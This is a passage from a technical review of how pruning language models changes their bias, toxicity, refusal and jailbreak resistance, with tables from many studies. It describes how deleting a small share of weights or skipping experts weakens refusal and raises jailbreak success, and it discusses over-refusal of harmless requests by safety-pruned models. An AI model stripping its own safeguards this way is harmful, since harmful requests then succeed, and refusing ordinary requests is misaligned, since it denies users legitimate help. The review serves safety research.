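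Averages over groups can also hide changes. With SparseGPT, overall bias on BBQ stayed fairly stable, but bias against individual groups sometimes changed a lot from one sparsity level to the next, with no clear pattern.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B either before or after removing half its weights. Fine-tuning after pruning produced a more capable assistant and kept toxicity on ToxiGen at or below 0.10%, compared with up to 0.75% for models pruned last. However, it also led to more stereotyped choices overall.

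### Why broken text looks harmless

The table's lowest figure for negative text is 0.4%, for Llama-2 after 60% magnitude pruning. According to Xu and colleagues, the output of such models was hardly language any more. The model gets a nearly perfect score because the classifier detects words and phrases that express contempt, and a string of unrelated words contains few of them.

Keyword detectors for refusals count gibberish as compliance. A pruned model that produces gibberish can therefore look less safe in a refusal test but safer in a toxicity test.

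The same study includes a clear example from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Separate classifiers score whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. After 60% magnitude pruning, the share of true answers from Llama-2 7B rose from 37.6% to 61.1%, but the share of informative answers fell from 92.7% to 41.5%. An answer that makes no claim can count as true, and the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 30.2% to 16.0%.

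A drop in toxicity is therefore an improvement only if the model can still write coherently. One way to check would be to have the judge set aside incoherent answers first, as Elluru and colleagues did for LLaVA, and then report toxicity among the rest. Loss of fluency can't explain the rise in Tülu-2's toxicity, since incoherent text should have lowered its score too.

### Pruning with bias in mind

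Proskurina and colleagues designed their method, Debias-SparseGPT, to prevent this kind of damage during pruning. The calibration data are pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. For each layer, the method looks for a pruned matrix Ŵ that minimises

½‖(W − Ŵ)X₀‖² + ½‖(W − Ŵ)X₁‖² + ‖(W − Ŵ)(X₀ − X₁)‖²

Here W is the original matrix, and X₀ and X₁ are the layer's inputs for the two sentences. The first two terms keep the layer's outputs for each sentence close to the original, as ordinary SparseGPT does. The third keeps the difference between the two outputs close to the original difference. If the original layer gives similar outputs for the two sentences, this term penalises a pruned layer for giving different ones. The third term doesn't remove bias that the original model had.

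In a side experiment, Proskurina and colleagues tested whether the method affects other kinds of harm. They pruned three models in the 1:4 pattern and gave them harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection covering weapons, cybercrime, harassment and similar subjects. They also sampled 1,200 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which tend to draw toxic continuations. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small safety classifier from Meta, judged the output. The table gives the share that it classified as unsafe:

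| Model | HarmBench: SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT | Toxicity prompts: SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | 19.0% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 42.5% | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

All the HarmBench rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 requests. Llama's unsafe answers would then have fallen from 53 to 38. The p-value ranges from below 0.001 to about 0.14, depending on how much the two sets of unsafe answers overlap. Across the three models, the total fell from 166 to 128, and even with no overlap the p-value would be about 0.03. This figure is rough because the models answered the same requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

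The experiment has no dense baseline for either test, so it can't show whether pruning itself made the models more or less safe. If the dense Llama gave unsafe answers to 15% of the requests, both methods made it less safe, Debias-SparseGPT by a smaller amount, but if the dense rate was 30%, both made it safer. Egashira and colleagues found that a dense Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 7.3% of requests, but they used different requests and a different judge, so their figure can't serve as the baseline.

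Debias-SparseGPT aims to bring pruned models back towards their original behaviour, but on UnQover it took Llama far past that point. The dense model chose the correct "not stated" answer 30.1% of the time, the SparseGPT version 35.6% and the Debias-SparseGPT version 60.5%. This large gain occurred only with the 1:4 pattern, which Proskurina and colleagues used for HarmBench. With 25% unstructured sparsity, the Debias-SparseGPT rate was 34.9%, and with the 2:4 pattern both methods gave 31.6%.

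The choice of calibration text sometimes mattered more than the bias-aware term. For Qwen pruned in the 2:4 pattern, Debias-SparseGPT scored 66.7% on BBQ and ordinary SparseGPT 64.1%. Adding 256 everyday dialogues to the stereotyped calibration sentences raised these scores to 78.6% and 75.2%, a gain of more than 11 points for each method. The bias-aware term added about 3 points.

### Perplexity as a guide to safety

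Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so it can miss the loss of a behaviour that depends on a few of them. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose that one token in a thousand begins a cautious answer, and that pruning cuts its probability from 90% to 10%. The average loss rises by log(9)/1000, or about 0.0022, and perplexity by 0.2%. The model has mostly stopped being cautious, but its perplexity has hardly changed.

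Mistral's result at 50% sparsity could be an example of this. Perplexity can also rise when stereotyping does not. In Rath and Maliakkal's experiment, magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity multiplied Gemma's perplexity by six without raising its stereotype score.

The result also depends on the dialect of the test text. Xu and colleagues found that Llama-2 13B with half its weights removed predicted standard English better than the unpruned model predicted African American English. A good average on standard English is therefore weak evidence of how well the model works for speakers of other dialects.

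In the cleanest comparison, Proskurina and colleagues made two pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the same 1:4 pattern and calibration data. The versions had perplexities of 8.17 and 8.19, but the first gave unsafe answers to 26.5% of the HarmBench requests and the second to 19.0%.

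## Removing whole neurons, heads and layers

The experiments so far mostly deleted scattered weights. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads or layers, which reduces computation even on ordinary hardware. Few studies have measured refusal after this kind of pruning. In the clearest result, four small models refused far fewer unsafe requests after losing some of their layers. How often they refused after retraining depended on whether the new training text included refusals.

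### How the methods choose what to remove

A neuron in an MLP block has weights in more than one matrix. Some compute its value and others carry that value onward, and deleting only some of them would leave matrices whose sizes no longer match. LLM-Pruner therefore gathers the weights that depend on one another into a group, and keeps or removes the group as a whole. It scores the groups with gradients, which measure how fast the model's prediction error changes as a weight changes. Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives an estimate of how much the error would change if the weight became zero:

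change in error ≈ |w · g|

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a larger weight of 2 with a gradient of 0 scores 0.

LLM-Pruner makes this choice once, using sample text. Probe Pruning, which Le, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses again for each batch of requests. It runs a small selection of the batch's tokens a few layers ahead and uses the resulting activations to score the channels, which are the numbers that a block feeds into its last matrix. The score of channel k is

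I_k = ‖X_k‖₂² · √(Σᵢ W_ik⁴)

where X_k holds the channel's activations and W_ik are the weights that multiply them. This amounts to squaring the Wanda score of each of those weights and combining the results into one number for the channel. The model then processes the whole batch without the lowest-scoring channels. The next batch may need different ones, so all the weights have to stay available, and the method saves computation but not storage.

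Layer removal often relies on a simpler measure. Each layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so a layer that adds little passes them on almost unchanged. Dhoka and colleagues used a score called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − cos(input, output)

One method scores each layer by how much it changes the activations on sample text, then removes the layers with the lowest scores. The score doesn't measure what the change does. A layer that changes the activations only slightly might still make the model more likely to refuse a harmful request. Removing some early layers can stop the model from refusing at all.

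### Why a missing part differs from scattered zeros

When Wanda deletes half the weights in a row, the other half still contribute to the output, and the errors from many small deletions partly cancel. Deleting a neuron removes its contribution to every output, which causes errors in all of them whenever a text would have activated it. Deleting a layer removes everything it would have added, so the next layer receives activations unlike those it was trained with.

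It isn't settled whether removing channels (width pruning) or layers (depth pruning) does more damage. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), LLaVA kept 90.9% of its performance after 15% width pruning and 72.2% after comparable layer removal, both without retraining. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), which used a new method for choosing the layers, found that removing them raised the perplexity of Llama-2 7B less than width pruning did. It also found that removing layers consistently improved speed, while width pruning brought limited gains. Neither comparison measured refusal.

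### Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, added a safeguard to Probe Pruning. When a request resembles known harmful ones, their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), exempts the channels that are most active on harmful prompts. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the model processes web text from C4 and two sets of prompts from WildJailbreak, one harmful and one harmless. For each set, the method records every channel's energy, the sum of its squared activations.
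2. When new requests arrive, the probe supplies fresh energies for the same channels.
3. The method converts the energies into shares that add up to 1. It then measures how far the new shares are from the harmful profile and from the harmless one.
4. If the new shares are closer to the harmful profile, the method reserves places for the channels with the highest energy on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels. The ordinary score decides which channels fill the remaining places.

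The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

Suppose there are two channels. A new request gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the harmful profile is 0.7 and 0.3, and the harmless profile is 0.4 and 0.6. The request is closer to the harmful profile (a divergence of 0.03) than to the harmless one (0.33), so the safeguard should switch on. The inequality printed in the paper would instead switch it on when the request is closer to the harmless profile. This is probably a misprint, because a figure caption describes the rule correctly.

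At a pruning ratio of 0.3, a block with 1,000 channels keeps 700. When the safeguard is on, it reserves 300 of these, and the other 400 are the remaining channels with the highest ordinary scores. Many reserved channels would have been kept without the safeguard, since high activity also raises the ordinary score.

Patel and colleagues expect the reserved channels, which are the ones most active on harmful prompts, to include the model's refusal circuitry. But these channels may simply be active on every prompt. Evidence from other models is mixed on whether refusal depends on a few identifiable parts. Elluru and colleagues found that refusal in LLaVA didn't depend on the components that had seemed most important for it, but *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) reports substantial safety gains from restoring selected neurons in vision-language models pruned with Wanda. Reserving 300 random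 channels would show whether AAPP's selection matters, but Patel and colleagues don't report such a test.

### The claim of 50% more refusals

The experiment tested the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B on WildJailbreak prompts that had not been used to build the profiles. Pruning skipped the first six and last three layers, so a ratio of 0.3 removed 30% of the channels in 23 of Llama-2's 32 layers. At that ratio, Llama-2 had a refusal rate of 0.32 with random pruning, 0.38 with Probe Pruning and 0.57 with AAPP.

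The rate was 0.57, compared with 0.38, a gain of 19 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. This is the best of the three results. The paper attributes both this gain and another of 37% to Llama-2, though one of the two presumably belongs to Qwen. Gemma's relative gain over Probe Pruning was 13%.

The claim of equal compute is plausible because both methods keep the same number of channels at a given ratio. With AAPP, Llama-2 reached a refusal rate of 0.5 at 10.3 billion operations per token, roughly four-fifths of what the dense model uses. But Patel and colleagues calculated the operation counts from the models' dimensions and didn't report running times, which would include any delay from the probe and the comparison of profiles.

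The paper doesn't give refusal rates for the dense models. AAPP preserved nearly all of Llama-2's refusals if the dense model refused 60% of the prompts, but lost 40% of them if it refused 95%. The paper's table of accuracy scores sets every dense model to a perfect 1.000, on the assumption that pruning can't improve on the original. That assumption is doubtful, since Hasan and colleagues found more refusals after light pruning.

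The paper also doesn't report an over-refusal rate, and it isn't clear that the 0.57 covers only harmful prompts. The table gives AAPP a false acceptance rate of 0.254 for Llama-2 at the same ratio. If that is the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse, it refused about 75% of them, not 57%. The lower figure might include harmless prompts, in which case part of the gain could be over-refusal. The higher accuracy with AAPP is evidence against this, because wrongly refusing harmless prompts should lower accuracy. For Llama-2, accuracy was 0.741 with AAPP and 0.624 with Probe Pruning. For Qwen, it was 0.858 with AAPP and 0.820 with Probe Pruning. But the text and the table give different values for some of these scores. For example, the text gives an accuracy of 0.575 for Probe Pruning on Llama-2.

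Patel and colleagues also measured toxicity, which for Llama-2 peaked at 0.044 with Probe Pruning and stayed near the dense model's level of 0.0075 with AAPP. They warn that lower toxicity at high pruning ratios may only reflect worse writing. Lower toxicity is also weak evidence that a model gives fewer dangerous instructions, since these can be worded politely.

AAPP probably preserves more refusals than Probe Pruning on prompts of this kind, but the paper doesn't state how many prompts it used, so readers can't calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance. The profiles and the test prompts come from the same collection, so the safeguard may work less well on harmful requests in another style. The safeguard also seems to make one decision for each batch (20 prompts in the paper), so a single harmful request among 19 harmless ones might not activate it.

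### Refusal after removing layers

Dhoka and colleagues removed layers from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested each model with 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. Before pruning, the models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts. After pruning but before any retraining, they refused 29% to 51%.

A model might refuse fewer prompts of every kind, or it might become worse at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones. The gap between its refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts helps to distinguish these cases. The gap is 0 if the model refuses both kinds equally often, and 100 points if it refuses every unsafe prompt and no harmless ones. The gaps below are calculated from the published balanced scores, which average the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered.

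| Model | Layers removed | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 66 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 46 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 48 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 70 | 45 |

The gap shrank in all four models, so removing layers did more than make them more willing to answer. It shrank even though the sample text used to choose the layers included the models' own answers to harmful prompts. Calibrating on refusals helped Chhabra and Khalili's models under Wanda, but it did not prevent large losses in these four.

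Some abilities were more fragile than refusal. All four models almost completely lost the ability to solve maths problems and to call software functions correctly. When scores are corrected for guessing, refusal ranks fifth of six abilities in order of damage, close to instruction following. The damage to other abilities also makes the lost refusals harder to interpret, because a phrase matcher looked for refusals in the first 300 characters of each answer and counted anything else, including nonsense, as compliance. Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the compliant answers were harmful.

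The evidence is weaker still for width pruning. AAPP tests only temporary channel removal and has no dense baseline, while LLM-Pruner's trustworthiness score does not involve harmful requests. No published study seems to compare refusal before and after permanent width pruning without retraining.

### The effect of retraining

Developers often retrain a structurally pruned model to restore its abilities, sometimes by distillation from the original. A safety test on the finished model therefore measures the combined effect of pruning and retraining. If the model refuses less, pruning may have damaged refusal, or the new training text may have taught the model to answer everything. If it refuses more, the text may have contained refusals. To separate the two effects, researchers need to test the pruned model before retraining it, and also retrain copies of it on different texts.

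Dhoka and colleagues did both. For the versions of Qwen below, they added small matrices to every layer and trained them on a million tokens, with answers written by the dense model. The versions differ in how they divided the tokens among six kinds of training text. One kind, meant for safety, mixed harmful requests with harmless instructions. The figures are percentages, some calculated from the published scores.

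| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 97 | 51 | 46 |
| Pruned only | 29 to 51 | 12 to 34 | 17 |
| Retrained, one-sixth safety text | 99 | 59 | 40 |
| Retrained, shares in proportion to damage | 68 | 9 | 59 |
| Retrained, no safety text | 50 | 6 | 44 |

Even without safety text, retraining brought the gap back almost to its original size, so the model could again tell the two kinds of prompt apart about as well as before, but it refused far less often overall. The gap was widest when the shares of retraining text were in proportion to damage. Safety text probably made up about 5% of that mix, because refusal had suffered less than most other abilities. With 100 prompts of each kind, differences of around 10 points could be due to chance, but the difference between 99% and 50% is far too large to be.

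The SmolLM2 result supports the same conclusion. After retraining on text that was one-sixth safety text, the model refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones. Those rates were 43% and 8% when the same number of tokens was allocated to restore as much overall ability as possible. A safety test on either retrained model would therefore have mostly measured the effect of the choice of retraining text.

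Dhoka and colleagues didn't retrain the dense models on the same mixtures. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions can weaken refusal even in an unpruned model, so a dense Qwen retrained without safety text might also have dropped to around 50%. If it stayed near 97%, the pruned model's low refusal rate would reflect damage from pruning that ordinary training failed to repair.

### Removing experts

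A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP block in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and assigns the weights used to combine their outputs. The model therefore computes little per token but has to store all the experts, which makes them an obvious target for pruning.

*REAP the Experts* (Lasby et al., 2026) scores each expert by the router's weights and the size of the expert's outputs. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *RAZOR* that size can be misleading. If three equally weighted experts have outputs of 8, 3 and 10, their average is 7. Deleting the expert with output 3 changes the average to 9, while deleting the one with output 8 changes it only to 6.5. Their method therefore estimates how well the remaining experts can make up for a deleted one. With a quarter of its experts removed this way, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 44.5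 on nine tasks, compared with 44.8 before.

None of the nine tasks tests refusal. Song and Zheng measured how far the models' predictions drifted on safety-related text, but this doesn't show whether a model refuses more or less. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) has a category called "Safety, Bias & Ethics", but its tests cover only gender bias, misconceptions and moral judgement. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found that deleting experts did less damage than merging them, and advises removing no more than 25% for products that generate text. That advice is based on tasks such as writing domain descriptions and email templates.

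The sample text probably matters here too. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model lost 30% of its experts under REAP. Its accuracy on one programming test was 28.1% when the sample came from C4 and 66.5% when it consisted of code, though on another programming test the two samples did about equally well. Szentmiklossy (2026), in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, varied the proportion of safety data while compressing two mixture-of-experts models. Expert compression turned out to be highly sensitive to it, and merging gave the most unstable results. The poster's abstract gives no refusal rates. (Researchers have also moved hazardous knowledge into particular experts in order to delete them, as in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), but that is pruning with a different aim.)

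### Skipping experts instead of deleting them

The best refusal data for mixture-of-experts models come from a milder change, keeping all the experts but using fewer for each token. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number used by a quarter to a third in nine models. Each model received 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside a jailbreak template that forbids apologies and disclaimers, and Llama Guard 3 classified the answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers for seven of the models.

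| Model | Plain: all experts | Change with fewer | Jailbreak: all experts | Change with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6% | 0.0 | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 3.4% | −0.6 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3% | +3.4 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 8.7% | +0.8 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | −0.6 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3% | 0.0 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 37.3% | −4.9 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

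The three increases under the jailbreak are statistically significant, and rerunning unmodified models never changed the rate by more than 2.75 points. People who read the Qwen1.5 answers without knowing which version had written them found a rise of 13.6 points in clearly harmful answers. Testing with plain requests alone would not have revealed the problem in Qwen1.5. Accuracy on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell by less than two points in the three affected models.

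Part of the cause is how a model weights its experts. Four of the models in the table rescale the weights of the selected experts to a fixed total, so the remaining experts count for more when the model uses fewer. The three affected models don't do this, so dropping experts shrinks the layer's output. When Potraghloo and colleagues kept every expert but reduced the weights, harmful answers increased in all three. When they dropped experts but restored the total weight, the increase remained only in Qwen1.5.

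They also measured how far a request moves the activations along the refusal direction, which Chhabra and Khalili had left out. With fewer experts, the activations at the last token of the prompt shifted towards the harmless side. Restoring their original position along this direction removed 97% of the increase caused at the first generated token in Qwen1.5 and 71% in OLMoE, while doing the same along random directions had no such effect. Of the 101 Qwen1.5 answers that turned harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token.

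Using all the experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens nearly eliminated the problem, with changes of −0.6, +0.6 and +1.3 points for Qwen1.5, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE. This remedy isn't possible once experts have been permanently deleted. Deletion also removes the same experts for every token, whereas skipping drops only those that the router ranks lowest for each token. Deletion could therefore affect refusal more than skipping does, but testing that would require giving the same 472 requests to models pruned with REAP or a similar method.

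## Pruning that targets harmful behaviour

Ordinary pruning methods delete the weights that a model seems to need least for general text, although some, such as AAPP, exempt certain channels to protect refusal. Other methods choose which weights to delete based on their effect on safety. Several of these made models refuse more harmful requests or write fewer harmful answers, in some cases after deleting far less than 1% of the weights. However, the models often refused more harmless requests too.

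### Weights that matter mainly for refusal

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines which weights of Llama-2 Chat support refusal. Many of them also support general ability. When the researchers deleted the weights most important for refusal from the 7-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% to about 35%, which is no better than guessing.

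About 3% of the weights mattered much more for refusal than for general ability. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so a model at 50% has lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, though the paper describes this loss of ability as mild.

Wei and colleagues also pruned the weights least relevant to refusal. This made the model slightly more resistant to adversarial suffixes and to altered sampling. Random pruning made it less safe, and reduced accuracy to below 50% once 10% of the weights were gone. The suffixes were prepared on the unpruned model, which may explain some of the improvement against them, but can't explain the improvement under altered sampling. Wei and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

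Chhabra and Khalili later did something close to this when they calibrated Wanda on refusals.

### Scoring weights by their part in unsafe answers

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for and deleted weights that support harmful answers. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that could perform the same task on their own. An "unsafe ticket" would be a subnetwork that produces harmful answers.

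They began by collecting answers from the model itself, since a weight can only be blamed for unsafe answers that this particular model gives. A safety classifier sorted the answers into safe and unsafe, and 32 varied examples of each went into the next step. There, every weight received two Wanda scores, one from the safe answers and one from the unsafe ones. Both scores ignored the tokens of the request. This needs no gradients, so a graphics processor with 18 gigabytes of free memory was enough for a 7-billion-parameter model. The importance of a weight is the ratio

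I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight of 0.5 reads an input whose norm is 6 on unsafe answers and 2 on safe ones. The scores are 3 and 1, and the ratio is 3. A weight of 0.1 on the same input scores 0.6 and 0.2, which gives the same ratio.

The size of the weight therefore cancels out, except for weights so small that ε matters. All the weights applied to a given input get nearly the same ratio, so pruning by this score should remove whole inputs rather than scattered weights. The ratio also doesn't measure how much safe answers depend on the input. An input with norms of 60 and 20 also has a ratio of 3, but deleting it would do far more damage to ordinary text.

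### One pass or many steps

Si and colleagues compared three ways of using these scores. One-pass pruning deletes 3% of the weights from every part of the model at once. Greedy pruning finds the matrix that seems most involved in unsafe answers, deletes 10% of its weights, recalculates all the scores and repeats until 3% of the model's weights are gone. Beam search follows the same steps but keeps five candidate models at a time. It is meant to favour candidates that still predict safe answers well but predict unsafe ones badly. The printed selection rule reverses this, presumably by mistake.

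The main results are for Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2. The unsafe rate is the share of answers to harmful HarmBench requests that a classifier flags as unsafe and that contain no refusal phrase. The over-refusal test uses harmless requests that sound suspicious. A model judge rated utility from 1 to 10 on a set of everyday tasks.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Unsafe | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
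| Dense | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| One-pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

One-pass pruning ruined the model by deleting only 3% of its weights, whereas Wanda can delete half of a model's weights and leave it usable. Greedy pruning and beam search used the same scores but did much less damage. They removed weights only from the last matrix in each attention block and each MLP block, and could adjust their choices after each step.

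Beam search cut the number of unsafe answers from 137 to 7, out of about 600. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the true rates are probably higher than the published ones because the classifier, Llama Guard 4, catches only 69% of violations in Meta's own test. The list of refusal phrases also includes "illegal", so a harmful answer containing that word could be counted as a refusal.

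### More refusals of both kinds

After beam search, Mistral-7B refused 93.2% of the HarmBench requests, up from 55.7%. Refusals rose by 37.5 points but unsafe answers fell by only 21.7, so about 16 points of the new refusals must have replaced answers that hadn't counted as unsafe. Some of those answers may have been harmful but missed by the classifier, and others may have been harmless.

The model also refused nearly half of the harmless requests in the test, twice as many as before. But the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests grew from 33 to 47 percentage points, so by this rough measure it had become better at telling them apart. Refusing so many harmless requests would still be a serious drawback for users, and the abstract's claim of "minimal utility loss" doesn't account for it.

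The same procedure worked on other models, with varying side effects. The figures below compare each dense model with its beam-search version.

| Model | Unsafe | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
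| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B SimPO | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

Over-refusal rose in six of the seven models. The exception was a version of Llama-3 whose safety training had been broken by further fine-tuning. Utility fell in all seven.

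Jailbreaks also worked less often after pruning. On Mistral-7B, the success rates of four automated attacks fell from 46–54% to 0.7–22%. In describing the attacks, Si and colleagues name only the dense Mistral-7B as the target. If they reused the same prompts on the pruned model, new attacks generated against that model might succeed more often.

After pruning, the model predicted the text of harmful requests almost as well as before, so it presumably still understood them. But it assigned a lower probability to the first word of an unsafe answer and a higher probability to refusal phrases. Pruning seems to have shifted the model's choice from complying towards refusing, which would explain why pruning also affected its responses to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

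### A few weights shared across kinds of harm

A pruned model might stop giving harmful answers because it refuses more or because it can no longer write them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* distinguishes these explanations by testing pruned models under jailbreaks that prevent refusal. The researchers worked mainly with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used gradients to estimate how much each weight helps the model write a harmful answer, then pruned the weights that help most, except those that matter for everyday instructions.

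The researchers deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. A classifier then scored answers from 0 (a refusal or nothing harmful) to 1 (full and specific help). The scores fell sharply in all three models, even under the strongest jailbreaks. When the researchers began the pruned model's answer with a few compliant words, the model went back to refusing. When they also removed its ability to refuse, it often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

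The pruned models kept most of their knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming ability. Instruction following declined the most, partly because they refused harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about financial advice. But over-refusal can't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, since the drop remained when the models couldn't refuse.

The same weights supported very different kinds of harm. Deleting weights chosen only from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions on physical harm. The sets of weights chosen from different harms overlapped substantially but shared almost nothing with the weights for answering trivia questions. A similar experiment could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly, so the result isn't just a consequence of the method.

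Deleting these weights doesn't erase the information stored in the model. Pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests. The deletion also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject makes a model misbehave on others. The researchers had to delete a different set of weights to reduce it.

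The clean separation between harmful answers and other abilities appeared mainly in models with safety training, and became clearer in the later stages of that training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had little safety training, showed no such separation once it could no longer refuse. Si and colleagues' main result comes from a model of the same family, so they may have strengthened refusal in Mistral-7B without removing much of its ability to write harmful answers. Testing their pruned model with refusal disabled would show whether this happened.

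### Keeping the weights that respond to a safety prompt

These two methods delete too little to compress a model. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* describes one that works at 20% and 50% sparsity. It compares a model's activations with and without a safety prompt, an instruction to decline anything harmful. The score resembles Wanda's:

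score = |W| · √max(S, 0)

where S is the squared norm of the weight's input with the safety prompt minus the squared norm without it. If an input is no larger with the prompt than without, all its weights score 0 and are the first to go. An input with squared norms of 25 and 16 gives S = 9, so a weight of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The researchers designed the method for models that take images as input, but they also tested it on Llama-2-7B Chat and Vicuna-7B v1.5, using the 2,250 jailbreak prompts of Hasan and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe, without and with the safety prompt.

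| Version | Llama-2, no prompt | Llama-2, prompt | Vicuna, no prompt | Vicuna, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 69.6 | 90.2 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 71.2 | 91.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 74.3 | 94.7 | 5.3 | 14.8 |
| Wanda, 20% | 72.0 | 94.4 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| Safety-Potential, 20% | 75.1 | 93.9 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 75.3 | 98.4 | 3.1 | 13.2 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 73.4 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
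| Wanda, 50% | 75.2 | 96.4 | 1.7 | 13.7 |
| Safety-Potential, 50% | 91.6 | 99.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

At 50% sparsity, Safety-Potential Pruning left Llama-2 much safer than the other methods did. Without any safety prompt, the pruned model was about as safe as the dense model with one. It scored 66.9% on a two-option test of logical inference, compared with 69.7% for the dense model and 62.8% for Wanda, so greater damage to the model's abilities doesn't explain the safety advantage. But neither this test nor the other one, which covers elementary science, would show whether the model refuses harmless requests.

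Vicuna had little safety training to build on and gained less than a point. With the safety prompt, its share of safe answers fell from 13.0% to 8.2%, although the method is supposed to strengthen the model's response to such prompts.

At 20% sparsity, the targeted method was hardly better than SparseGPT, and all three ordinary methods also made Llama-2 somewhat safer. This partly supports what Hasan and colleagues found with light pruning. The gain for SparseGPT was 4.7 points, or 106 prompts. McNemar's test would give a p-value of at most about 0.003 for this gain and 0.14 for Wanda's smaller one. These upper limits assume that no jailbreak worked on both the original and the pruned model, and they are rough because many of the prompts share a task or a template. At 50% sparsity, where Wanda's gain was 5.6 points, the comparison with Hasan and colleagues is harder because they counted incoherent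 answers as successful attacks, while Llama Guard can classify them as safe.

### How much of the gain is lost ability

As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure on two models that read images, replacing the safety prompt with a neutral one, "You are a helpful assistant". If safety improves just as much with the neutral prompt, the method's success can't come from finding weights that respond to safety.

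When pruned to 20% sparsity with the safety prompt, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B gave safe answers to 99.0% of the requests in FigStep, a jailbreak test that hides harmful text in images, compared with 75.6% when pruned with the neutral prompt. At 50% sparsity, the neutral prompt led to more safe answers, 100% compared with 89.2% for the safety prompt. However, the version pruned with the neutral prompt correctly answered 47.5% of questions on a test of reading text in images, compared with 57.5% for the other version.

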